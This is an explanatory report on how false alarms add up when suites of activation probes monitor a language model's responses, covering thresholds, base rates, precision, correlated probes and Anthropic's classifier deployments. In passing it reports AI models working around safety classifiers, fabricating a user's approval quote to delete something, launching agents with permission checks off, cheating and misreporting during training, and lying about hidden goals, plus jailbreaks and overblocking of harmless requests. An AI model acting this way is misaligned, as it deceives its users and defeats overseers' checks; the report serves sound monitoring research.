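# False alarms when many activation probes check every model response

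## What a probe suite does and what counts as a false alarm

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal states of a large language model and scores the text for one property, such as whether it helps someone write malware or whether the model is lying. AI companies use probes to monitor their deployed models. A probe suite is a set of probes that all score the same response. Every probe sometimes flags a harmless response, and these false alarms become more frequent as the suite grows. Real misbehaviour is rare in ordinary traffic, so false alarms can outnumber the real cases. An operator needs to know how many false alarms to expect from a suite and how to reduce them.

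### From activations to an alarm

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers, typically several thousand, and passes it to the next layer. These lists, called activations, encode information about the text that the model uses to produce its next token, and a classifier can use the same information.

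The simplest kind of probe is linear. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the standard recipe. The developer collects texts with and without the property of interest, runs them through the model, saves the activations from one layer near the middle, and fits one weight for each number in the list. To score a token, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products. To score a whole text, it averages over the tokens:

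score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations of the n tokens, w is the list of weights and b is a constant.

Averaging scores over a long text can hide a short harmful passage. Suppose a response of 400 tokens contains 20 consecutive tokens of working malware that score 5 each, while the other 380 score 0. The average is 0.25, which may be hard to tell from the average for a harmless response. If the probe instead averages within a sliding window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest window, the same response scores 5. Kramár and colleagues tested windows of this length, a running average in which each new token counts for half, and attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. A drawback of taking the maximum is that a longer text offers more chances for one stray passage to score high.

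The best way to get a single score from a probe depends on the property it detects. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a wrong answer could do real harm. Plain averages and learned weights worked better than maxima, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on its whole context. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) appended a question to the transcript, such as whether the model had done anything the user did not ask for. They filled in "Yes" and then "No" as the answer, and took the difference between the two probe scores.

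All these methods produce a single score, which raises an alarm if it is above a threshold the operator picks. Hollinsworth and colleagues plot one episode in which a large open-weight model works on a side task hidden from its user. The probe's score crosses the threshold, which the researchers had set for 1% false positives, at the step where the side task begins.

### Hits, false alarms and AUROC

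A benign response is one that contains none of the misbehaviours the suite is meant to detect. A developer tests a probe at a given threshold by running it on labelled responses and counting how many of each kind it flags. The figures below are invented and describe a test on 100 responses that contain the probe's target misbehaviour and 10,000 benign ones.

| | Target misbehaviour | Benign |
|---|---|---|
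| Probe fires | 75 | 100 |
| Probe does not fire | 25 | 9,900 |
| Total | 100 | 10,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of benign responses on which the probe fires, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. The detection rate is the share of misbehaving responses on which it fires, here 75%. Each rate comes from a single column of the table, so neither depends on how common misbehaviour is in real traffic.

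Both rates depend on the threshold, and researchers often prefer to report one number that does not, usually AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate across all thresholds. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen misbehaving response scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means every misbehaving response scores higher than every benign one.

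AUROC is useful for comparing probes in general, but it is little help to an operator choosing a threshold. It averages over all pairs of responses, and most of those pairs involve ordinary benign responses with low scores. False alarms come from the small fraction of benign responses with the highest scores. For example, a malware probe might score 2% of benign responses, such as security lessons that quote malicious code, above all real malware, and the other 98% below it. Its AUROC would be 0.98, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold would fall inside that top 2% and the probe would catch no malware. The probe in the table could have the same AUROC and catch three quarters of its targets.

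Something close to this happened in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), which tested a monitor on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an AI agent reads. The monitor had to predict from activations whether the agent would carry out the planted instructions. It reached an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold fixed in advance to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried them out. Gao flags this result because he had set a minimum of 40 such cases beforehand. The AUROC also refers to single attempts by the agent, while the 5% refers to cases of ten attempts each, which probably explains part of the gap. Two other monitors in the same study, with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, did much better, catching 64% and 72% of their targets respectively at the 5% setting. The one with the higher AUROC caught less,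 but the two had different tasks, so this is more an illustration than a fair comparison.

### Why developers run several probes

A probe does only a little arithmetic on activations the model has already computed in producing its response. Having a second language model read every response can double the cost of running the service. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of that of a language-model classifier with comparable accuracy, and McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use about a million times less computation. Adding a twentieth probe therefore takes almost as little computation as adding the first. McKenzie and colleagues imagine running more than 50 probes, each for a different concept, on every interaction.

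The other reason to use many probes is coverage. A probe learns the property in its training examples, so a malware probe shouldn't be expected to detect lies. Even "deception" may be too broad for one simple probe, because Hollinsworth and colleagues point to evidence that models represent different forms of deception differently. They instead trained a single, more powerful probe on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. A developer can therefore sometimes replace several narrow probes with one broad one.

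Some probes are meant to detect misuse by people, and others to detect misbehaviour by the model itself. Anthropic described probes against misuse in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on tests and safeguards that accompanied the model's release in April 2026. Anthropic restricted the model to vetted partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The probes covered three categories of cyber use. Prohibited use, such as developing computer worms, is hardly ever benign. High-risk dual use, such as writing exploits, has some benign purposes but could do significant harm. Dual use, such as detecting vulnerabilities, is frequently benign. The probes blocked nothing in this release, so that trusted defenders could work freely. For models on general release, Anthropic planned to block prohibited uses and, in many or most cases, high-risk dual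 use. It now blocks both categories on its Opus and Sonnet models.

These categories make the phrase "false alarm" ambiguous. Suppose a security engineer asks the model to look for holes in the engineer's own code, and the probe for vulnerability detection fires. The probe has correctly recognised a harmless use of the activity, so the alarm is true if the target is the activity but false if the target is harmful intent. The operator has to choose the target before counting false alarms. Some false alarms are also deliberate. When Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5, a later model for general use, it explained that its classifiers keep a "safety margin", blocking some requests that are probably harmless to make sure of catching the dangerous ones. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a case of overblocking from June 2026, in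 which a journalist's question "What is protein?" moved the conversation to a weaker model.

When a probe is meant to detect the model's own misbehaviour, it is hard to establish whether an alarm is false. Hollinsworth and colleagues built probes for knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. In one test, two models gave the same denial of having a certain hidden goal, but one of them had the goal and was lying. If a probe flagged both denials, a reviewer who saw only the text could not tell which alarm was false. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, but at thresholds carried over from its training data it still flagged 3% of the honest denials while catching 94% of the lies.

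### What an alarm triggers, and the unit for counting it

An alarm may only add an entry to a log, or it may block the response, trigger a second check or send the response to a human reviewer. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic said that a blocked request through the API came back with a reason, while in the company's apps a less capable model answered instead. For cyber misuse, a probe screens all Fable 5 traffic and passes whatever it flags to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block. This follows the design of Anthropic's earlier Constitutional Classifiers. Depending on what the alarm does, a false alarm may waste a little computation, take up a reviewer's time or frustrate a user. These consequences determine how many false alarms the operator can accept.

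A probe's false-positive rate also depends heavily on the unit in which alarms are counted. The probe scores tokens, but an operator may count alarms per step of an agent's work, per response, per conversation or per task. In Gao's example, a monitor that fires independently on 5% of harmless attempts will fire at least once in 40% of tasks that consist of ten attempts. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. If each session held ten responses and triggers were independent, 5% of sessions would mean only about 0.5% of responses. The reported figure also includes justified triggers, so it is not a false-positive rate in any unit.

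From here on, this report counts alarms per response. If three probes fire on the same response, that counts as one alarm, because a reviewer has only one response to read. The alarm is false if the response is benign. Occasionally the wrong probe fires, such as a malware probe on a response that contains a lie but no malware. That alarm still counts as true because it leads the reviewer to real misbehaviour.

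### The running example

One imaginary service with fixed numbers will serve to work through the problem.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Responses per day | 1,000,000 |
| Responses per day that contain misbehaviour | 10 |
| Probes in the suite | 20, one per misbehaviour |
| False-positive rate of each probe | 1% |
| Alarms that reviewers can read per day | 1,000 |

On benign responses, each probe's scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On responses that contain the probe's own target, the same curve is shifted up by 3 standard deviations. The other 19 probes score such a response as if it were benign. A separate assumption covers whether the 20 scores on one response tend to rise and fall together.

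These numbers determine everything else about a single probe. The threshold is 2.33 because 1% of a standard normal curve's area lies above it. The target's curve centres on 3, so 75% of targets score above the threshold and are caught, as in the table of counts above. The AUROC is the probability that a random misbehaving response scores higher than a random benign one. The difference between their scores has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is 0.983. A stricter threshold that flags only 0.1% of benign responses would cut the detection rate to 46%, and a looser one that flags 5% would raise it to 91%, but neither would change the AUROC.

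These are good probes by published standards. Hollinsworth and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 for their strongest probes on two benchmarks of sabotage by AI agents. McKenzie and colleagues' probes had an average AUROC of a little over 0.91 and caught about 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. The example's use of a normal curve is more doubtful. It simplifies the arithmetic, but the thresholds lie in the upper tail, which can be much fatter for real benign scores, as Gao's result on AgentDojo suggests.

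## Working out how many alarms can be afforded

An alarm budget is the highest any-alarm rate an operator can handle. The any-alarm rate is the share of benign responses on which at least one probe in the suite fires. In the running example, the limit is reading time. Reviewers can read 1,000 alarms a day and the service produces 1,000,000 responses a day, so the budget is 1,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.1%. Reviewers also have to read true alarms, but there are at most 10 a day, so they barely change the figure.

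The budget applies to all 20 probes combined. At a false-positive rate of 1%, even one probe would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, ten times the budget.

### Budgets for reviewing and for blocking

Real review teams can be much smaller than the one in the example. According to Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, researchers monitoring its own staff's use of its models read about 50 trajectories (records of an agent's work) a week by hand. One of the automated monitors flags about 1% of the traffic it checks, and a second stage discards 95% of those flags before a person sees them. These monitors are language models, not probes, but the limit on human attention is the same. If the imaginary service could review 50 of its 7,000,000 responses a week, its budget would be 0.0007%.

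If an alarm blocks a response automatically, nobody has to read it, and the budget depends on what a wrong block costs the user. Suppose a response has probability p of containing misbehaviour. Blocking it is worthwhile if

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a wrong block)

If missing a harmful response is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a benign one, the operator should block any response with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. This policy would still be right even though nearly all the blocked responses could be benign.

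Whether to loosen a threshold should depend on the extra responses it would block, because an average over all blocks can hide how many wrong blocks come with each extra catch. Suppose a single probe from the example were solely responsible for catching the 10 misbehaving responses a day. Loosening its false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1% would raise its detection rate from 46% to 75%, or about 2.9 more catches a day. It would also add 9,000 wrong blocks a day, about 3,100 for each extra catch. The looser threshold is justified only if a miss does more than about 3,100 times as much harm as a wrong block.

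### How many of the alarms will be true

Precision is the share of alarms that are true. It depends on the base rate b, which is the share of all responses that really contain misbehaviour, as well as on the detection rate d and the any-alarm rate f. Bayes' rule combines them:

precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

The top line is the share of all responses that contain misbehavior and are flagged. The bottom line is that share plus the share of all responses that are benign and flagged.

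In the example, b is 10 in 1,000,000, or 0.001%. Suppose the suite uses its whole budget (f = 0.1%) and catches every misbehaving response (d = 1). It then raises 10 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day. Precision is 10 / 1,010, or about 1%, so reviewers read about 100 alarms for every real case.

For half the alarms to be true, there can be only 10 false alarms a day, the same as the number of true ones. The any-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, a hundredth of the rate the reviewers have time to handle. The table shows the same calculation for base rates ten times lower and ten times higher, still assuming that the suite misses nothing.

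| Misbehaving responses per day | Base rate | Precision at a 0.1% any-alarm rate | Any-alarm rate at which half the alarms are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 9% | 0.01% |

Precision is almost proportional to the base rate, so an operator who knows the base rate only to within a factor of ten can predict precision only to within about a factor of ten.

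Better detection improves precision only slightly. At an any-alarm rate of 0.1%, raising the detection rate from 46% to 100% would increase precision from about 0.5% to 1%. Cutting the any-alarm rate to 0.01%, with detection still at 100%, would increase precision to 9%.

A stricter threshold also loses targets, so a probe can rank responses very well and still be of little use within the budget. The single probe from earlier, which has to catch all 10 cases, has an AUROC of 0.983, but at a false-positive rate of 0.001% it catches only 10% of its targets. That gives one true alarm and ten false ones a day, so far fewer than half the alarms are true. With the example's bell-shaped curves, half would be true only at a threshold so strict that the probe caught less than 2% of its targets, or about one case every five days.

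### The same problem in intrusion detection

This problem arose in computer security long before activation probes existed. The classic statement of it is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which expanded a 1999 conference paper. An intrusion detection system searches a network's logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, 1,000,000 log records a day and two attempted intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in about 10 records. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000, twice that of the running example. A single security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms.

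Even if the system detects every intrusion, it needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be true. Lowering the detection rate to 70% only reduces this to 58%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are true, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, not to recognise intrusions.

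Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 events a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 produces only about 100 false alarms a day. One officer might manage to read them all, but Axelsson worried that the officer would stop bothering. Nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, so Axelsson turned to research on people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that most operators would lose faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false.

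By that standard, the suite in the running example could stay within its budget of 1,000 alarms a day and still fail, because 99% of them would be false. An operator should therefore work out two limits, one from the time reviewers have and one from the precision they need to keep taking alarms seriously. In the example, the second limit is a hundred times stricter if reviewers need half the alarms to be true. A second check between the suite and the reviewers can help meet that limit by filtering out some of the false alarms.

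Axelsson also compared the requirement with published tests. Systems that flagged anything unusual had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some other systems, including the best of those that looked for known attack patterns, came close to meeting the requirement, though one of the main tests used simulated traffic. Axelsson had assumed the base rate and called for real measurements.

Security practitioners have since accepted this argument. Lecture notes from UT Austin warn that frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore or disable a system, and an O'Reilly article recommends better logging and more finely tuned detectors. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher et al., 2022) argues that researchers should study false positives as closely as true positives. For a probe suite, that would mean finding out which kinds of harmless responses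 set off each probe.

### How rare misbehaviour is in practice

Nobody has a reliable base rate for misbehaviour in public traffic. The closest figures come from Anthropic's monitoring of internal traffic, which includes its staff's ordinary work and test transcripts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports that the model worked around safety classifiers or broke security checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model outputs). In one case, the model needed a user's approval to delete something, so it made up a quotation from the user. It prepared to launch other agents with their permission checks switched off in fewer than 0.001% of completions. Anthropic also put attempts to get around restrictions below 0.01% for Claude Opus 5, released in July.

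With the example's traffic, those ceilings would mean up to 100 and 10 cases a day, respectively. The example's base rate of 0.001% is so far plausible, but the true rate for a given service could easily be ten times higher or lower. The published numbers are upper limits on what the monitors flagged, and the monitors may have missed cases. Anthropic's staff also use the models differently from the public.

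How often a model misbehaves depends heavily on the setting and on what counts as misbehaviour. During reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, the same underlying model was rewarded for cheating in about 0.06% of episodes on a large family of coding tasks. It misreported its work in 0.18% of episodes on another set. It attempted to cheat far more often, in roughly 20% of episodes on a set of tasks it shared with other recent models.

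The most serious incidents are much rarer. In September 2026 Anthropic described searching about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training, for cases where its models had broken into real systems over the internet. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious, a rate of about one in 120 million transcripts. But all four happened in hacking exercises that had internet access by mistake, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use.

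An accident provides some evidence about misuse by people. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, recounts that about 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's data-labelling contractors ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biology, over a period of eleven months. Anthropic later had a language model check the transcripts it had kept. Apart from deliberate safety tests, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. However, contractors doing paid work are not typical users.

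An operator can estimate the base rate on its own service by having reviewers carefully audit a random sample of the responses that the suite did not flag. Suppose the service produces a million responses a day, reviewers confirm 5 true alarms a day among the flagged responses, and the audit finds 2 cases of misbehaviour in 400,000 unflagged ones. That suggests that the suite misses about 5 cases a day, out of about 10 in all, so its estimated detection rate is 50%.

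With misbehaviour this rare, a smaller audit will usually find none, but finding none doesn't rule out a fairly high rate. If a share r of unflagged responses contains misbehaviour, a random sample of n will contain none with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So if the operator checks n responses and finds no misbehaviour, they can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n.

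If an audit of 3,000 responses finds no missed cases, the rate of missed cases could therefore still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 a day in the example. To lower this limit to 0.001%, reviewers would have to read 300,000 responses, which would take their entire capacity for 300 days. If they set aside 100 reviews a day for a year, the limit would be about 0.008%, or 82 missed cases a day.

A language model can read a much larger sample than people can. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of 300,000 benign responses, people have only 300 to check. But the limit of 3/n assumes that the auditor recognises every case. If the auditor recognises only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. Misbehaviour that looks innocent in the text, such as a false denial of a hidden goal, could escape both people and models.

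Anthropic did something like this when it assessed Mythos Preview. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and testing, and chose a substantial minority of them by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not rely on a model's scores. They did not find many important cases that the automated monitors had missed. That much reading can show that a monitor misses a lot, but it can't establish a rate of one in 100,000. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic acknowledged that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise well, and called this an inherent limitation of behavioural tests.

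### How Anthropic set and revised its budget for Fable 5

Developers rarely argue in public about how many false alarms to accept, but Anthropic did so when it released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic has not shown that all the safety classifiers involved are activation probes. The first screen for cyber misuse is one, and the biology classifier may work differently, but the trade-off is the same for both.

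When Anthropic launched the model on June 9, 2026, it set the classifiers' safety margin much wider than for any earlier model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this let the company offer the model's other abilities to everyone. A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, prompts meant to get past the safeguards. Many jailbreaks work for only a narrow range of requests, and with a wide margin, those may be requests that were probably harmless anyway.

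Anthropic at first blocked almost everything in biology, though it expected this to frustrate legitimate users. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. If that meant 0.5% of responses, the example's traffic would produce 5,000 alarms a day. Human reviewers could not keep up with that many, but switching to a weaker model needs no reviewer. It is also less disruptive for the user than a refusal, since the weaker model can often still help.

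Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, pointed out that an average of 5% means little to people whose work keeps setting off the classifier. Biology was the obvious example, as the blocked question about protein showed. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the safeguards cut Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%.

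Anthropic had planned to secretly weaken the model's answers when users seemed to be developing advanced language models. After an outcry, it made that safeguard visible, apologised, and told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Researchers at Amazon also found a way around the cyber safeguards. The US government responded with export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access to the model. When access resumed on July 1, a new classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic said it also flagged more harmless coding and debugging.

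The biggest reduction came in August, when Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the biology classifier should block, described the harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related switches to a weaker model fell by about 85%. That figure includes justified switches as well as false alarms, so we can't work out the false-positive rate from it. Anthropic continued to block requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledged that professional biologists still could not use the model for research.

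The number of alarms allowed has also varied with how dangerous each model is. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 is less capable at hacking than Fable 5, and its classifiers trigger 85% less often. Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than Fable 5, and Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin for it. Anthropic still reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, partly because it had improved the safeguards.

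The best argument for accepting so many false alarms is that the alternative may be worse for users too. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that Anthropic would not have released the model without the strict safeguards, so users would have had the weaker model all the time instead of 5% of the time. And if a single miss could help someone build a biological weapon, it could do millions of times as much harm as a wrong block, so an operator could rationally block requests with only a tiny chance of being harmful.

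That reasoning depends on guesses about how likely a catastrophe is and how much harm it would do, and the harm from wrong blocks is easy to underestimate. Wrong blocks mainly affect people such as doctors, biologists and security engineers, whose work may itself prevent harm. Mowshowitz defended the launch but wanted Anthropic to bring the rate down to 1% and then 0.1%, since the vast majority of requests are not malicious.

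The argument is much weaker when people have to read the alarms. A wrong block may be acceptable in exchange for an extra catch, but too many false alarms can make reviewers overlook true ones. If reviewers reading 1,000 alarms a day become careless and dismiss half of the real cases, the suite in effect catches half as many. Attackers can take advantage of this. Axelsson mentions security lore, dating back at least to 1948, that the best time to get past an alarm is during normal working hours, when the guards are used to it going off for no reason.

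## How false alarms add up across probes

The budget of 1,000 alarms a day covers all 20 probes together, but developers usually measure each probe's false positive rate separately. To calculate how often at least one probe raises a false alarm, they also need to know how often the probes fire on the same responses.

### Independent probes

The simplest assumption is that the probes are independent, meaning that whether one fires on a benign response has no bearing on whether the others do. A probe with false-positive rate p fails to fire with probability 1 − p, so all K probes fail to fire with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. In every other case there is an alarm:

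any-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

| Number of probes | Any-alarm rate at 1% per probe | Any-alarm rate at 0.1% per probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |

In the running example, 20 probes that each have a 1% false alarm rate produce an any-alarm rate of 18.2%. That is about 182,000 false alarms a day, and reviewers can read only 1,000. The suite would catch about 8 of the 10 real cases, so roughly one alarm in 23,000 would be true. Cutting each probe's false alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave about 20,000 false alarms a day.

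Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. Weisstein's *Multiple Comparisons Problem* gives the same formula for any set of independent tests. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) checked the formula by simulating a school trial that measured 20 outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. At least one false positive occurred in 64.4% of the simulated trials, compared with the 64.2% predicted by the formula.

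A suite can be much larger than 20 probes. Spanioli and David (2026), in *GateWatch*, ran 1,000 very small probes alongside a language model, and the model kept 97–98% of its normal speed. If 1,000 independent probes each had a false-positive rate of 0.1%, together they would flag 63% of benign responses.

### Bounds that hold for any suite

Real probes are not independent, but the any-alarm rate is still at least as high as the highest of any single probe's rate, because every response that sets off that probe counts as an alarm for the suite.

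The combined false alarm rate is also no higher than the sum of the probes' individual rates. Let N be the number of probes that fire on a benign response. The average of N equals the sum of the individual rates, even if the probes are related, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. N is at least 1 when a response is flagged and 0 when it isn't, so the share of benign responses that are flagged can't exceed the average of N.

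In the example, the bounds are 1% and 20%, or 10,000 and 200,000 false alarms a day. The suite reaches the lower bound if all 20 probes fire on exactly the same responses, and the upper bound if no two fire together. Even the lower bound is ten times the budget, so probes with a 1% false-positive rate exceed the budget however much they overlap. The upper bound implies that allowing each probe a twentieth of the budget (the Bonferroni correction) keeps the suite within budget, even when the overlap is unknown.

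The 18.2% figure for independent probes is already close to the upper bound because independent rare events almost never coincide. They therefore behave much like events that cannot coincide, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024). An operator can expect far fewer false alarms than the upper bound only if the probes tend to fire together.

Adding probes can also reduce detection if the operator holds the false-alarm rate fixed. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested three probes for different forms of deception by AI agents: stating falsehoods, concealing facts and being evasive. At a target of 2% false positives per turn, the falsehood probe alone caught 21 of 37 deceptive runs, while a combined detector, which fired when any of the three probes fired, caught only 14 of 39. Nearly all the deception in the test was falsehood, so the other two probes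 had little to catch. The combined detector must have used a stricter threshold for falsehood, or it would have caught at least as many runs as the single probe. At a 5% target, the single probe caught all 37 and the combined detector caught 29 of 39.

### Why probes fire together

The probes in a suite read the same activations, often from the same layer. Two linear probes can have quite different weights and still give related scores, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others and both probes may pick up one of the directions of large variation. For two linear probes with weights w₁ and w₂, the correlation between their scores is

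(w₁ᵀ Σ w₂) / √(w₁ᵀ Σ w₁ × w₂ᵀ Σ w₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, a table of how strongly each pair of activations varies together. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used a covariance-weighted comparison of this kind for probes that detect truthfulness. It predicted almost perfectly how well a probe trained on one kind of text would work on another. Earlier work had found only a moderate correlation, 0.59, when it compared the weights without the covariance.

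Developers also reuse training data across probes. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) describes 55 probes, one for each type of harm, all trained with the same 10 ordinary prompts as safe examples. Many of these probes could plausibly flag a harmless text unlike any of those 10. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained their deception probes on the same set of simple facts and varied only the instructions to be honest or dishonest.

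The properties that probes detect can overlap. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared lying with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features. Lying and sycophancy shared 41 of the 100 features most associated with each. Some of that overlap has little to do with dishonesty, because sycophancy also shared 24 features with judging whether film reviews are positive.

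Probes can also share mistakes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published truth, lie and deception probes on examples in which the truth conflicted with another cue. In one set, the model had to put its answer in square brackets, and the correct answer broke that rule while the wrong answer followed it. Every probe failed at least one of the three such tests. Many tracked whether a response followed instructions, or how likely the model was to produce it. An honest but unusual response could therefore set off several lie detectors at once.

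False alarms from detectors that read the same text don't always overlap much, though. *ByteMark* (2026) measured false positives in a search for watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that mark a text as machine-written. The search tried six ways of splitting the text into tokens, and its false-positive rate was close to the combined rate of six independent detectors.

### How much correlation helps

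Suppose the scores in the running example still follow normal curves, but every pair of probes has a correlation of 0.5 on benign responses. Each score is then the sum of a part U that all 20 probes share and a part Eₖ that belongs to probe k alone:

score of probe k = √0.5 × U + √0.5 × Eₖ

U and the Eₖ are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For any fixed value of U, the scores are independent and the earlier formula applies. On a typical response, with U = 0, each probe has a 0.05% chance of crossing the threshold of 2.33, and the suite has a 1% chance of raising an alarm. On an unusual response, with U = 2, those chances rise to 9.9% and 87%. Averaged over all values of U, the any-alarm rate is 10.5%, or about 105,000 false alarms a day.

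Each probe fires as often as before, for a total of about 200,000 times a day. An average of 1.9 probes now fire on each flagged response instead of 1.1, so fewer responses are flagged. The table repeats the calculation for stricter thresholds and for a correlation of 0.9. In the last row, each probe has a twentieth of the example's budget.

| False-positive rate of each probe | Any-alarm rate if independent | With correlation 0.5 | With correlation 0.9 |
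|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.2% | 10.5% | 3.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.98% | 1.46% | 0.48% |
| 0.005% | 0.100% | 0.088% | 0.031% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the any-alarm rate is 43% below the independent rate in the top row but only 12% below it in the bottom row. This is because normally distributed scores with a moderate correlation rarely reach their extremes together. If one of two such probes fires, the other also fires 13% of the time at the 1% threshold but only 2% of the time at the 0.005% threshold. An operator who tightens the thresholds to meet the budget therefore loses most of the reduction in alarms that correlation gave at looser thresholds.

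Real scores may behave differently, because a few odd inputs can push many probes to extreme scores at once. Suppose 1 in 1,000 benign responses is odd enough that all 20 probes score 4, and scores on the rest are normal and independent. At a threshold of 3.89, each probe fires on 0.105% of benign responses. Independent probes with that rate would together flag 2.1% of benign responses, but these flag only 0.2%, because an odd response that sets off all 20 probes counts as one false alarm.

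The oddities still add false alarms. Without them, the same thresholds would flag only 0.1% of responses. But because the probes' false alarms overlap, the total is much lower than expected from each probe's rate alone.

### The effective number of tests

Geneticists have a similar problem when they test many genetic markers for a link to a disease. People tend to inherit neighbouring markers together, so the tests are correlated, and a correction that treats them as independent is too strict. As a shortcut, geneticists often estimate an effective number of tests M, the number of independent tests that would produce as many false positives. A study of juvenile arthritis, *Association of the IL-10 Gene Family Locus on Chromosome 1*, treated its 53 markers as 30.9 independent tests. For a suite of probes that each have a false-alarm rate of p, the any-alarm rate would be 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ.

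*A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* gives two common formulas for M. Both use the eigenvalues λ of the correlation matrix, which show how the total variation is divided among independent directions. If K tests are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1. If the tests are identical, one eigenvalue is K and the rest are 0. The method of Cheverud and Nyholt uses the variance of the eigenvalues:

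M = 1 + (K − 1) × (1 − Var(λ) / K)

Li and Ji instead add up a contribution from each eigenvalue. An eigenvalue below 1 contributes its own value, and one of 1 or more contributes 1 plus its fractional part. For 20 probes with pairwise correlations of 0.5, one eigenvalue is 10.5 and the other 19 are 0.5. Cheverud and Nyholt's formula gives 15.25 effective tests, while Li and Ji's gives 1.5 + 19 × 0.5 = 11.

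The any-alarm rates in the table correspond to effective numbers of 11 when each probe has a false alarm rate of 1%, 15 at 0.1% and 18 at 0.005%. Li and Ji's formula is almost exactly right for the example's original thresholds, but at 0.005% it predicts an any-alarm rate of 0.055%, while the true rate is 0.088%. The formula uses only the correlation matrix, which contains no information about the threshold, so it gives the same effective number at every threshold and can't be right for all of them.

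In the example with the oddities, both formulas err in the opposite direction. The correlation between any two of those probes is only about 0.016, because the oddities make up so little of the data. Both formulas therefore give an effective number of about 20, when the true number at that threshold is about 2, so they would overestimate the any-alarm rate by a factor of ten. The error arises because correlations mostly reflect the ordinary responses in the middle of the curve rather than the extreme ones that cause false alarms.

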